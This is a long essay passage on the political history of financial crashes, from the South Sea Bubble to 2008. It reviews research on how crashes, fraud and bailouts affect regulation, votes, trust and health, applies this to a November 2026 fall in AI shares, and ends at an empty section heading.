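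Mobs crowded into Westminster after the South Sea Company's shares crashed in 1720. When Parliament met on 8 December, about three months after the collapse, its members argued over whom to blame, according to "First Parliament of George I" in *The History and Proceedings of the House of Commons*. Some people thought no existing law could punish the company's directors. Lord Molesworth replied that the Romans had no law against killing one's father until somebody did it, and then they sewed the culprit into a sack and threw him into the Tiber. He said he would be satisfied to see the directors suffer the same fate. William Shippen thought the ministers who should have supervised the directors were even guiltier. Robert Walpole, soon to lead the government, and his allies answered that when a city is on fire, wise men put out the flames before they look for the arsonists.

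The Commons rejected Shippen's proposed wording for its address to the king by 261 votes to 103. A day later it agreed without a vote to promise to punish those who had caused "our present Misfortunes". Within two weeks it had ordered a bill against "stock-jobbing", a term of abuse for trading shares.

Public anger at fraud led to action sooner than anger at trading did. In 1721 the Commons expelled John Aislabie, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Parliament confiscated much of the wealth of the South Sea Company's directors. But Parliament did not pass a general law against stock-jobbing until 1734, during another fall in prices.

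Parliament gave some help to investors who had lost money. Velde (2025), in *Britain's Debt Restructuring, 1717–22*, calculates that the last people to buy lost the most, and that Parliament moved some of their losses to other investors, though far less than it could have. The crash had left taxpayers with a large gain at the investors' expense. Parliament kept part of this gain at first, then gave up the rest in 1722. Many of the people who were angry in 1720 therefore wanted a bailout, unlike those in later crashes who were angry that somebody else had received one.

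### The revolt against George Hudson

George Hudson, a draper from York, became the most powerful railway promoter of the 1840s. He chaired several large companies, including the York and North Midland, in which Charlotte Brontë held shares. As long as he paid high dividends, few shareholders asked where the money came from. By early 1849, railway shares had been falling for more than three years and dividends were shrinking. At a meeting that February, a shareholder in another of Hudson's companies asked why it had bought a block of railway shares for more than the market price, and it emerged that Hudson had sold them.

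Shareholders set up committees of inquiry at George Hudson's companies. The committees found that he had taken company money and that one railway, the Eastern Counties, had falsified its accounts to pay dividends it had not earned. Hudson resigned his chairmanships within months. The companies pursued him for the money, but nobody prosecuted him. His seat in Parliament, which he held until 1859, protected him from arrest for debt.

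Falling dividends made shareholders look at the accounts, but they were angry with Hudson because he had cheated them. They could hope to recover money from him, but not what they had lost in the market. Some did not feel entitled to be angry about those losses. Brontë wrote to her publisher that people who had lost only their savings should be careful how they complained, because the railway crash had left others almost without their daily bread.

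Parliament took much longer than the shareholders to act. A House of Lords committee examined railway audits in 1849, but the bills that followed failed. Railways did not have to publish accounts in a standard form until the Regulation of Railways Act of 1868, which followed another railway crash.

### The Pecora hearings

By early 1933 about 13 million Americans, roughly a quarter of the workforce, were unemployed, and thousands of banks had failed. Few Americans had owned shares, so stock losses can explain only a small part of the public's anger. Voters had already voted out President Hoover in November 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt won 42 of the 48 states.

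A Senate committee had been investigating the stock market since 1932. In January 1933 it hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, to question the bankers. Charles Mitchell, the head of National City Bank, admitted that he had sold shares to his wife at a loss to avoid income tax, and he resigned within days. The public also learned that the partners of J.P. Morgan, the country's most famous bank, had paid no income tax for 1931 and 1932.

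Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, agrees with an earlier historian that evidence about bankers' salaries and tax returns was irrelevant to the causes of the crash. That seems right, but the evidence was highly relevant to people without work, because it showed them that some of the bankers had stayed rich and paid no income tax.

Congress passed the Securities Act in May 1933, which required companies to disclose information when they sold shares to the public. In June it passed a banking law that insured bank deposits and restricted banks' dealings in shares. A year later it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supervise the markets. The laws addressed different grievances. Deposit insurance protected people who had never bought a share, and the disclosure rules helped investors, but none of the laws dealt with unemployment.

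### Enron, WorldCom and the share analysts

In the dot-com crash, the worst scandals came well after prices began to fall, so anger at losses can be roughly separated from anger at fraud. By June 2001, before the scandals, technology shares had been falling heavily for more than a year, and the Nasdaq had lost more than half its value. Yet confidence in big business had hardly changed. According to Gallup polls that Romano collected, 28% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of it, compared with 29% a year earlier. By June 2002 the figure had fallen to 20%, the lowest since at least 1990. Fraud may not explain the whole drop, because share prices had also fallen further.

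Enron, an energy-trading company that had hidden debts in separate entities, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its employees lost their jobs and, in many cases, their retirement savings, because more than half the money in the company's 401(k) plan was in Enron shares. The company also locked employees out of their accounts for part of that autumn while it changed the plan's administrator, and the shares kept falling. The 2006 law that encouraged automatic enrolment in retirement plans also made it easier for workers to sell their employer's shares.

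The House of Representatives held its first hearing on Enron in December 2001. In April 2002 it passed a bill that stalled in the Senate. In late June the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. About five weeks later, and three months before congressional elections, President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created a board to oversee auditors, restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts.

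Share analysts also drew public anger because investors had relied on their recommendations without knowing how much the analysts' employers earned from the companies they praised. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, used a state law about eighty years old to obtain emails in which analysts disparaged shares they were publicly recommending. In 2003, ten investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate research from investment banking.

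Outside business law, the political effects were small. Dagher calls them "at best muted" and gives several reasons: the losses fell mostly on better-off households that had not borrowed to invest, no banking crisis followed, the recession was short, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 came to dominate national politics.

### Bailouts and protests after 2008

Americans were angry about the 2008 financial rescue before Congress approved it. On 29 September, two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the House rejected a $700 billion plan to support the financial system, then passed a revised version four days later. The following March, the insurer AIG, which the government had saved from collapse, paid about $165 million in bonuses. Within days the House voted to tax such bonuses at 90%, but the bill never became law. The government eventually got back more than it had invested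 in banks, but that did little to calm people who thought it had rescued the wrong people.

People who were equally angry about bailouts could want opposite laws, as two protest movements showed. The Tea Party, which began in early 2009, opposed government aid, taxes and regulation. Occupy Wall Street, which began in September 2011, protested against inequality and the political power of corporations, especially financial firms.

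Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, well before the Occupy protests. The act made banks hold more capital, created a bureau to protect borrowers and gave regulators a way to close large financial companies. It also required regulators to write 390 rules, and five and a half years later they had finished 267.

In Ireland, house prices roughly halved and the state took on enormous bank losses. In 2011 the ruling party suffered the worst defeat of any government in the country's history. In Spain, protests against inequality and corruption helped produce a new party, Podemos, and the two main parties' combined share of the vote then fell from an average of about 80% to about 55% in 2016.

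Anger about bailouts can also make a crisis worse. When Japan's government offered 685 billion yen in the mid-1990s to deal with failed housing lenders, the backlash made it reluctant to use more public money. It did not act decisively until a full banking crisis in 1997 and 1998, when it made 30 trillion yen available.

Dagher compared countries' banking rules in surveys from 2001 to 2011 and found that rules tightened more where the banking crisis had cost the government more. This fits the contrast between the crashes of 2000 and 2008. It also suggests that a fall in AI shares would produce much less anger if the losses stayed with shareholders than if governments had to rescue the lenders that financed the data centres.

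### Banner's argument

The legal historian Stuart Banner, in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), argues that most of the major English and American securities laws of the previous three centuries came right after crashes. He was writing about whether computers would lead to new laws, and he expected them to change share trading without doing so, as the telegraph and the telephone had.

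According to Banner, many people have distrusted speculators since the 1690s, believing that shares are unusually easy to manipulate, that speculators influence governments, and that trading produces nothing. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1791 that ships lay idle because their owners had gambled their money on stocks. Banner argues that restrictions are unpopular while prices rise because too many people are making money. When prices fall, some of the market's defenders become critics, and politicians can pass laws that would have failed a year earlier.

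Banner lists falls in English share prices in 1720, 1733–34, 1746–48, 1753–56, 1758–62 and the early 1770s. Parliament considered new rules in the early 1720s, 1733–34, 1746, 1756, 1771 and 1773. Only the fall of 1758–62 has no matching proposal. Prices were falling in about a third of the years between 1720 and 1775, so the match is unlikely to be chance. But several falls came during wars, when the government needed to borrow and had its own reasons to worry about the market.

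In February 1826 the New York State Assembly voted 60 to 26 against a proposal that would have let larger shareholders inspect a company's books. One member said it was better to let Wall Street "shave in their own way". That July, six of the 67 companies on the New York Stock Exchange failed, and twelve more failed over the next few months. *Wall Street's First Corporate Governance Crisis* (Hilt, 2009) describes a series of criminal trials, most of which ended without a conviction, and angry newspaper reports of "swindling". In its next session the legislature passed a large package of investor protections, including rules on financial reporting and the election of directors.

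This supports Banner less strongly than it seems to, because share prices had begun to fall in late 1825, before the assembly voted against the proposal. Legislators changed their minds after the failures exposed fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley also followed the exposure of fraud. It came more than two years after prices peaked but only months after Enron collapsed.

| Prices began to fall | Scandal or failure | Response | Delay after prices began to fall | Delay after the scandal or failure |
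|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1720 | Parliamentary report on South Sea fraud, February 1721 | Confiscation of directors' estates, July 1721 | About 1 year | 5 months |
| August 1845 | Hudson exposed, February 1849 | Standard railway accounts, 1868 | About 23 years | About 19 years |
| September 1929 | Mitchell's testimony, February 1933 | Securities Act, May 1933 | 3 years 8 months | 3 months |
| March 2000 | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 2 years 4 months | 8 months |
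| October 2007 | Lehman's failure, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 2 years 9 months | 22 months |

The delays in the last column depend partly on which event one picks, and hindsight makes it easy to pick a late one. Even so, falling prices seem to make a law possible, while a scandal or a failure often determines when it comes. Falling prices also contribute to scandals, because companies find it harder to hide fraud when they can't raise new money.

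Opinion polls support part of Banner's mechanism. Between 1990 and 2003, the percentage of Americans with a great deal of confidence in big business tended to be higher when the S&P 500 was higher. The correlation was 0.55 to 0.59, so share prices can account for about a third of the variation in confidence. This is a rough estimate because it is based on only fifteen polls.

It is less clear who the satisfied investors were. Only a small part of the population owned shares in 1720 and 1929, so "too many people" must have meant an influential minority. Now that most American adults own shares, more voters have a reason to oppose new restrictions during a boom, and more would lose money in a crash.

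### Crashes without laws and laws without crashes

Banner calls his pattern a general trend and accepts that some crashes led to no new law. The best-known American case is the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The SEC had long wanted control over financial derivatives, such as contracts based on share indexes, and tried to use the crash to get it, but Congress refused. Exchanges introduced automatic pauses in trading and Congress later gave the SEC some emergency powers, but no reform on the scale of the 1930s followed.

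Romano notes that the crash of 1987 did not coincide with a corporate scandal. The decade's famous insider-trading cases had begun more than a year earlier. She doubts that the lack of a scandal fully explains Congress's response to the crash, because Congress regulated trading in grain futures in 1921 after a collapse in farm prices, without any scandal. Politics inside Congress also mattered, because different committees supervised the SEC and the derivatives regulator, and neither wanted to lose authority.

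Banner's own mechanism may explain the aftermath of the 1987 crash better than the absence of a scandal does. The S&P 500 ended that year slightly higher than it began, and even its low was about twice its level in the summer of 1982. Unemployment kept falling, and the index regained its peak in less than two years. Most people who had invested for several years still had a profit, so the fall removed only part of their reason to defend the market. The fall of November 2026 has been similar in this respect so far, since the S&P 500 was still about 6% higher on 4 December than at the start of the year.

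New market regulation does not always require financial turmoil, although Romano concludes that turmoil is a necessary but not sufficient condition for it. Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, while prices were still rising. The act stopped people from forming companies without Parliament's approval, and the South Sea Company had pushed for it to hold back rivals competing for investors' money. Parliament also passed a railway law in 1844, before the worst of the mania.

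Unfair access to a boom can anger people as much as losses in a crash. China created its securities regulator in 1992 after investors rioted in Shenzhen, and a summary published by ECGI, a European network for research on corporate governance, cites this as an example of crisis-driven regulation. The rioters, who had not lost money in a crash, had queued for forms to apply for new shares and suspected that officials had kept many of the forms for themselves.

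### Scandals and laws in 26 countries

For *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) searched newspaper archives and legal records in 26 countries, going back to 1800 in some of them. They found 2,244 corporate scandals, counting only events that caused a public outcry, and 1,081 new regulations on accounting, company management and investor protection. Their broad search partly avoids the problem of relying on famous cases, which can't show how often a scandal leads to a law.

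They then tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped predict a new regulation, and whether regulations helped predict new scandals, after allowing for national income, inflation and lasting differences between countries. The table compares a country that had at least one such event in each of the previous three years with a country that had none.

| In each of the previous three years | Change in the chance of a scandal this year | Change in the chance of a regulation this year |
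|---|---|---|
| At least one scandal | +31 percentage points | +6 percentage points |
| At least one regulation | +12 percentage points | +13 percentage points |

In an average year, a country had about a 29% chance of a scandal and a 21% chance of a new regulation. Three years of scandals raised the chance of a regulation only moderately. This link appeared only between the Second World War and 1970, and it was clear in emerging markets but not in developed ones.

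The lack of a link between scandals and new rules after 1970 may be partly a measurement problem. Japan had only eight years without a scandal in that period and Britain only six, so researchers had few such years for comparison. The method also counts a minor accounting standard and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as one event each, so it could miss a tendency for scandals to produce a few very important laws.

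The results are only an indirect test of Banner's claim, because Hail and colleagues counted scandals rather than crashes. They added financial crises, including stock market crashes, to some of their calculations, but this did not improve the predictions. This is some evidence against the idea that a crash is enough by itself. However, the measure combined crashes with inflation, currency, debt and banking crises, and the study left out most banking law, which countries often change in response to a financial crisis.

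The stronger link, from regulations to later scandals, could mean that new rules fail, perhaps because managers move their misconduct to areas the rules don't cover. It could also mean that the rules work, by turning common practices into scandals. Before 1977, American companies that bribed foreign officials often treated the bribes as a cost of doing business. Congress then made such bribery a crime, and the SEC brought eight cases over the next ten years and more than fifty over twenty. Hail and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart with their data.

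### Rules that weaken during booms

In the ten cases Dagher studied, governments usually loosened financial rules or supervised less strictly while prices rose, and often encouraged the boom with subsidies or cheap credit. After the crash, voters usually removed the government, and its successor tightened the rules. Many of these rules were undone during a later boom.

Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in June 1825, near the height of the next great boom in company shares. Some members who supported repeal had money in the new companies. In 1933 the United States restricted combining ordinary banking with dealing in shares, and those restrictions lasted until November 1999, four months before the Nasdaq's peak. Supervision can also weaken without any change in the law. The SEC's budget, adjusted for inflation, stopped growing in the second half of the 1990s just as trading soared, then increased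 rapidly after the crash.

This extends Banner's argument. If rising profits make new restrictions unpopular, they should make old ones unpopular too. A boom would then weaken a country's rules when it needs them most.

Like the famous technology booms, Dagher's ten cases all ended badly, so they cannot show how often loosening rules leads to a crash. He also relied on historians who already knew how each boom ended and had reason to look for mistakes. Sweden is an exception. It deregulated its banks in the 1980s and had a severe crisis in the early 1990s, but Dagher found little sign that politicians had promoted risky lending or let supervision weaken. Its response to the crisis was also milder than most.

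### The quality of laws made after crashes

Romano's main complaint about laws passed after crises is that the remedy often has little to do with the cause. People who have promoted an idea for years can present it as the answer to the latest crisis. She examined four parts of Sarbanes-Oxley: fully independent audit committees, limits on auditors' consulting work, a ban on company loans to executives, and certification of accounts by executives. Reformers had proposed some of these long before Enron failed. No state required any of them, and Congress ignored the research available at the time, most of which suggested that they would do investors little good.

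Romano also thought the costs fell unfairly on small companies. In an early survey, companies with less than $25 million in revenue expected to spend an average of $222,200 on outside help with the new rules, or at least 0.9% of their revenue. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue expected to spend at most 0.06%. Only ten small companies answered, as she acknowledges, and some of the spending was probably a one-time cost of setting up new systems.

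Other scholars have similarly criticized earlier and later laws. *Wasting a Crisis*, the libertarian Cato Institute's summary of a book by the legal scholar Paul Mahoney, reports that he found the data did not match the usual belief that unregulated markets caused the Depression. Romano also cites research that found little manipulation or fraud before the 1929 crash. According to Davis (2015), the law professor Stephen Bainbridge said that Dodd-Frank's rules on how companies govern themselves had no basis in empirical research.

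Defenders of Sarbanes-Oxley concede some of this. In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) accepts that Congress drafted the law unevenly and skipped some of the usual scrutiny, but he thinks it improved how companies were run. He says there was not yet enough data to compare the costs and benefits of some provisions. He thinks the attacks on the law were so fierce partly because many legal scholars believe that American states improve company law by competing to attract companies, and Romano does want to return these matters to the states.

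Romano's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the word "quack" in her title suggests. She left out the parts of Sarbanes-Oxley that dealt most directly with Enron's failure, including the new board to oversee auditors and the rules on disclosing hidden debts. She also objects that the securities laws of the 1930s did not revive the economy, which is an odd test for disclosure laws. A fairer test is whether investors got better information at a reasonable cost, and Romano and the laws' defenders still disagree about that.

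New York's laws of 1827 are a good example of legislation that addressed the problems behind a crisis. Hilt found that companies were much more likely to have failed in 1826 if their directors controlled many more votes than they had paid for, often by voting shares that belonged to the company itself. Many of the new rules prevented this, and other states followed New York. The legislature also made some mistakes in its anger, imposing harsh duties on directors and later withdrawing some of them when it became clear that they might slow economic growth.

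Romano accepts that politicians facing an election will not wait for calmer times to act. She therefore suggests that every emergency financial law Congress passes include a mandatory review after a few years, which would make it easier to remove rules that turned out to be useless or too expensive. But if Dagher is right, the review could easily fall during the next boom, when companies have the most money for lobbying and voters have the least interest in restrictions. Congress might then remove the useful rules along with the bad ones.

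## Measured effects of financial losses on votes, trust and health

The crashes of 1720, 1929 and 2008 combined losses on investments with some mixture of fraud, unemployment and failed banks, so their histories can't show how much anger the losses alone would have caused. Statistical studies, which can sometimes separate these causes, have found large political changes after banking crises, and some illness and violence after falls in share prices. There is much less evidence that losing money on shares, by itself, changes how people vote or leads them to protest.

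### Elections after banking crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 national elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a banking crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Far-left parties made no clear gains. The figures on extremist parties begin in 1919 because parties can't be classified reliably from earlier sources.

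A comparison of before and after can mislead, because banking crises usually bring recessions, and a recession might help extremists even if every bank survived. Funke and colleagues therefore compared recessions with one another. They found each year in which a country's output per person peaked before falling, and checked whether a banking crisis began at about the same time. Then they measured how far the far-right vote had moved one, two, three, four and five years after the peak. In simplified form, their equation is

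change in far-right vote = country's usual change + F (if the banks failed) + N (if they didn't) + adjustments for growth and inflation

If recessions alone were responsible, F and N would be about the same. The table gives the estimates after five years in log points, which are close to percentages when the change is small.

| Type of recession | 1919–2014 | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
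| With a banking crisis | +33 | +38 | +36 |
| Ordinary, without a banking crisis | +8 | +22 | +9 |
| Severe, without a banking crisis | +12 | +26 | +29 |

Funke and colleagues summarise the first figure as a rise of about 30% relative to far-right parties' earlier vote share, so a party with 6% of the vote would end up with about 8%. The gain after an ordinary recession is much smaller, and over the whole period it is barely distinguishable from zero.

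Between the wars, however, far-right parties gained after every kind of recession. The estimates for severe recessions without a banking crisis are also very imprecise, because there have been fewer than twenty since 1950. Five years after the peak, their effects are indistinguishable from those of banking crises in the postwar data.

Finland shows how much can depend on the classification of a recession. Funke and colleagues cite the True Finns, whose vote share rose from 4.1% in 2007 to 19.1% in 2011, as an example of what happens after a financial crisis. But their tables list no Finnish banking crisis in those years, and they classify Finland's 2008 recession as a severe one without a crisis. The party had campaigned heavily against rescue loans for other eurozone countries, so voters can be angry about bailouts even if their own banks are sound.

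Other political effects differ more clearly between recessions with and without a banking crisis. After banking crises since 1950, governing parties won a share of the vote about 4 percentage points lower than usual, and parliaments contained about one more party. In severe recessions without a banking crisis, support for the government tended to rise for a few years.

Protest also increased after banking crises. Funke and colleagues counted general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people. The average country had about 1.2 per year before a crisis and just under 3 per year after it. Demonstrations almost tripled and riots doubled, though riots increased mainly in crises between the world wars. Protest hardly changed after ordinary recessions.

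Most of these effects faded. The far-right gain was largest about five years after the crisis began, and after eight years it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Where the study puts stock market crashes

Funke and colleagues counted only systemic banking crises, in which banks suffer runs or heavy losses and then fail, merge under pressure or need public help. They deliberately left out stock market crashes, currency crashes and government defaults because they considered broader definitions less precise. Readers could easily miss this exclusion, because people often cite the results as evidence of what "financial crises" do to politics.

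The study therefore classifies the American recession that followed the dot-com peak of 2000 as an ordinary one, along with the downturns that began in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland in 2001. It also classifies the American recession that began in 1973 as ordinary, although the S&P 500 fell 48% in 1973 and 1974. The crash of 1987 isn't in the comparison because no American recession followed it until 1990.

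If a fall in AI shares caused a recession but spared the banks, the second row of the table, where the political effects are small, would be the best guide in this study. The first row would be more relevant if losses on data-centre loans brought down important lenders.

This evidence is useful but indirect. The ordinary recessions had many causes, including high interest rates and expensive oil, and their average could hide a real effect of the few that came with a share crash. An average near zero can also include real changes in individual countries. In the Netherlands, the Pim Fortuyn List, a new anti-immigration party, won 17% of the vote in 2002, soon after the dot-com crash, though few people would attribute that result to the price of technology shares.

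The study would also miss some American anger, because it counts votes for separate far-right parties in elections to the lower house of parliament. The Tea Party worked inside the Republican Party, so its supporters' votes look like ordinary Republican votes.

### Bailouts, blame and long depressions

*The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary for general readers by Funke and colleagues, offers several possible reasons why banking crises are different. Voters may see an oil shock or a war as bad luck but a banking crisis as the result of bad policy and favouritism. Governments usually bail out the banks, which is very unpopular. Banking crises may also cause uglier disputes between borrowers and lenders, or increase inequality more. The researchers did not test these explanations in their study, though the first two fit the anger over bank rescues after 2008.

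Other research gives more weight to the depth of the slump. Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism* reviews several of these studies. The economic historians Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke examined 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. They found that one year of falling output did little to help extremist parties, but a depression lasting years helped them a lot.

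Markus Brückner and Hans Peter Grüner found an effect in much milder conditions. In rich countries between 1970 and 2002, the far-right vote was about one percentage point higher when growth was one point lower. This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of ordinary recessions in the larger study. One possible reason for the difference is that a country can grow slowly for years without being in recession.

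Unemployment alone may also not be enough to increase far-right votes. Matt Golder studied Western European elections from 1970 to 2000 and found that unemployment increased votes for right-wing populists only where there were many immigrants.

On this evidence, an AI crash that caused only a short recession would probably increase support for extremist parties only slightly. The increase could be much larger if the crash left many people out of work for years, even if no large bank failed.

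### Experiments that gave people shares

Studies of whole countries can't isolate the effect of owning shares, because shareholders differ from other people in age, income and much else. Researchers can solve this problem by giving shares to people chosen at random.

Before the Israeli election of March 2015, Jha and Shayo (2018, *Valuing Peace*) assigned 1,036 Jewish voters to receive shares, or vouchers to buy them, worth about $50 or $100. Another 309 voters served as a comparison group. Most of the investments tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies or share indexes. For up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell a tenth of their holdings each week, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. They also answered questions about politics in separate surveys. They didn't know the surveys were connected to the investments, so they had little reason to give the answers they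 thought the researchers wanted.

The investments changed how participants voted. Their support for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks with the Palestinians, was 4 to 5 percentage points lower than the comparison group's 36%. Their support for left-wing parties was 4 to 6 points higher than the comparison group's 25%. A year later, the participants who could still be reached remained further to the left than the comparison group. Participants had apparently come to see conflict as a larger risk to the economy. Their views on economic policy moved slightly to the right, if at all.

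Some of the investments in the experiment fell in price, so it also provides evidence about losses. Jha and Shayo cashed out about a third of the participants just before the election, while the others still held their investments on election day. A right-wing vote counts as 0, a centre vote as 0.5 and a left-wing vote as 1. The table shows how far each group's average differed from the comparison group's.

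| Price of the investment | Cashed out before the election | Still held on election day |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | +0.067 | +0.055 |
| Fell | +0.084 | +0.005 |

People who had a loss on paper voted much like people who had received nothing. People whose loss was final changed their votes about as much as people who had made money. The shift hurt the governing party, Likud, but it doesn't look like anger, because voters punishing the government for their losses should have moved much further than those with gains. The investments also had no measurable effect on participants' mood or satisfaction with life.

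A worker whose 401(k) has fallen usually has a loss on paper too, while a retiree who must sell shares to pay the bills makes the loss final. The evidence that only final losses affect votes is weak, because each figure in the table has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03 and Jha and Shayo describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

The larger weakness is that the money was a gift. If a $100 investment fell by 20%, the participant was still $80 richer than before the experiment. Someone who loses $80,000 of retirement savings might react very differently, but researchers could not ethically impose such a loss to find out.

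*How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017) describes a related British experiment on economic values. Participants received up to £50 to invest over six weeks, and more than 60% of them had never owned shares. Some invested real money in shares, some invested pretend money, and some invested in assets tied to the results of baseball teams.

The people with real money in shares moved to the right on questions such as whether success comes from merit or luck. The shift was 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. The effects of pretend money and baseball investments were too small to distinguish from zero. Support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from roughly 24%. These figures come from a preliminary draft, but the abstract of a later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's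 *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020), also reports a shift to the right.

This result supports part of Banner's argument that people defend the market while they are making money from it. But Margalit and Shayo found little sign that the shift depended on how well a person's investments had done, so taking part seemed to matter more than making a profit.

A sharp fall in the market may weaken this support. Margalit and Shayo cite research by the political scientist Jason Barabas on proposals to move part of Social Security, the American state pension, into private investments. Public support for these proposals rose when share prices rose, and dropped more sharply when prices fell. When a poll asked people directly, most said that a weak market would not change their minds. Barabas's research is some of the best evidence that falling share prices affect opinions about policy, but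 it shows people becoming warier of the stock market rather than angry at anyone.

### Lost trust after fraud

There is firmer evidence that fraud affects people who lost nothing in it. In *Corporate Scandals and Household Stock Market Participation* (2016), Mariassunta Giannetti and Tracy Yue Wang compared American states where many corporate frauds had come to light with states where fewer had. After frauds became public in a state, fewer of its households owned shares. Even households that had never owned shares in the dishonest companies sold shares in honest ones.

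Frauds might come to light most often where the local economy is already in trouble, and that trouble alone could explain the selling. To address this, Giannetti and Wang used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients across the country had to find new auditors, who re-examined the accounts and exposed more wrongdoing. Share ownership fell further in states where Andersen had more clients. A loss of trust is therefore the most likely explanation, although the study observed what households did with their money, not how they felt.

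Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker studied Bernard Madoff's fraud in *Trust Busting* (2018). Madoff, a New York investment manager, had for years paid clients with other clients' money. When he was arrested in December 2008, his firm's statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. The victims were concentrated in certain communities, often because they had heard about Madoff from friends. Residents of those communities later withdrew money from other investment advisers, who had done nothing wrong, and put more in banks.

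Madoff's fraud came to light during the worst financial crisis in decades, when people everywhere were moving money to safer places. To account for this, Gurun and colleagues compared communities with many victims to those with few. But Madoff's victims were unusually wealthy and closely connected, so other frauds might not spread distrust in the same way.

These studies fit the polls from the dot-com crash, in which confidence in big business dropped only after Enron failed. They also suggest that people who lose trust after a fraud may quietly move their money, which a politician or journalist looking for protests could miss.

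### Hospital admissions and domestic violence

Losses on shares can harm people's health. *Worrying about the stock market* (Engelberg and Parsons, 2013) compared daily share prices with the records of every hospital in California from 1983 to 2011. When shares fell by about 1.5%, a fairly ordinary drop for a bad day, hospital admissions rose by about 0.26% over the next two days. The increase was roughly twice as large for conditions such as anxiety, panic attacks and depression, and nearly all of that increase came on the day of the fall.

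Hospitals averaged 11,665 admissions a day, so 0.26% is about 30 people. Engelberg and Parsons estimate that falling share prices caused about 3,700 admissions a year in California. On the day of the 1987 crash, admissions jumped by more than 5%. They didn't drop below normal the next day, although the market recovered about half of its losses.

Because the reaction came within hours, worry is a more plausible cause than worse diets or dropped health insurance, which may follow financial losses but take longer. The effect of a fall was twice as strong if the market had also fallen the day before, and a large fall did more harm after a calm period, when it was more surprising.

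The hospital records don't show which patients owned shares. Some may have feared for their jobs, since admissions responded to the share prices of local companies. But admissions also responded to the share prices of distant companies, which suggests that worry about investments played a part. Most upset people never go to hospital, so the study probably misses most of the distress. It also measures reactions to price changes on single days, so it can't show what happens when prices stay low for years.

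Hannes Schwandt's study of older Americans addresses that question more directly. He used stock market booms and busts to estimate how gains and losses affected retirees who owned shares. According to HKU Business School's *The Violent Ripple Effects of Stock Market Losses*, he found strong effects on physical health, mental health and survival. This matters for an AI crash because older households own a large share of the market.

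The same article describes *The Disutility of Stock Market Losses*, a study of domestic violence in which Pursiainen and Lin (2023) compared American police reports from 2001 to 2016 with a share index built for each state. They matched the market's performance from Monday to Friday with violence between partners that weekend. A 13% fall over the week was followed by about 2.7% more reported incidents. Gains were not followed by a matching decrease.

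Several details suggest the losses were responsible. The link was stronger where more people owned shares, and it did not appear for other crimes such as robbery or drug offences. Local factory closures and mass layoffs didn't explain it. But the study compares places, not households, so it can't confirm that the violent partner had lost money. Police reports also miss many attacks because victims often don't call the police.

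If the effect is proportional to the size of the fall, the S&P 500's loss of 8.6% in the week to 20 November 2026 would mean about 1.8% more reported domestic violence across the United States that weekend. The link lasts only for the week of the fall, so a long, slow decline might cause less violence than a steep fall in a single week.

In both studies, some of the people who suffered had never chosen to take the risk. Neither study measures anger at companies or governments. Distress doesn't necessarily lead to public anger, because people who blame themselves for a bad investment or are ashamed of losing money may say nothing about it.

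### From a crash to public anger

There seems to be little direct evidence on votes or protests after crashes that hit shares but not banks, and none of the studies above provides any. Individual elections are a poor substitute. In 1988, a year after the October 1987 crash, George H. W. Bush, the governing party's candidate, won 40 of the 50 states. In November 2002, a month after the dot-com crash reached its low, the president's party gained seats in both houses of Congress. In November 1974, after share prices had fallen almost as much as in the dot-com crash, the president's party lost 49 House seats.

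It is hard to learn much from these results about how share prices affect votes, because other things were also on voters' minds. The economy was growing in 1988, voters in 2002 were thinking about terrorism and a possible war with Iraq, and in 1974 President Nixon had just resigned over Watergate and inflation was above 10%. At most, the results show that a governing party can avoid defeat in an election after a large share crash.

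A better test would compare places within one country, as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues did for jobs and pay. Researchers could test whether the governing party lost more support after 2000 in counties where people had owned more shares. Those counties differ from others in many ways, so the comparison would have to follow each county over time.

The evidence so far is strongest for bank failures. Banking crises are linked to political upheaval in many countries, both before and after the Second World War, although nobody has established how much of the link comes from bailouts. The political effects of long unemployment are also well supported, though they depend on local conditions. For fraud, the statistical evidence is about trust, and the evidence about anger comes mainly from the histories of men like Hudson and companies like Enron. The two kinds of evidence are consistent, so it seems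 reasonable to count the effects of fraud as well supported too.

It is still conjecture that savers would turn on companies or politicians simply because their accounts had shrunk. This may be more likely now than in 2000, because people whose employers put them into a fund automatically may feel that somebody else gambled with their money, or less likely, because many of them rarely look at the balance. The experiments can't show which, since everyone in them had to follow the investments every week.

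## Opinion polls on AI and the question of blame

Before the sell-off of November 2026, most Americans disliked AI and many worried about a crash, but neither attitude is the same as anger after a loss. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens their job can still be glad that it has lifted their 401(k), and someone who enjoys using a chatbot every day may be furious when their account halves. Pollsters often asked about AI and occasionally about a crash, but they couldn't measure anger about losses people had not yet suffered.

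### Dislike of AI during the boom

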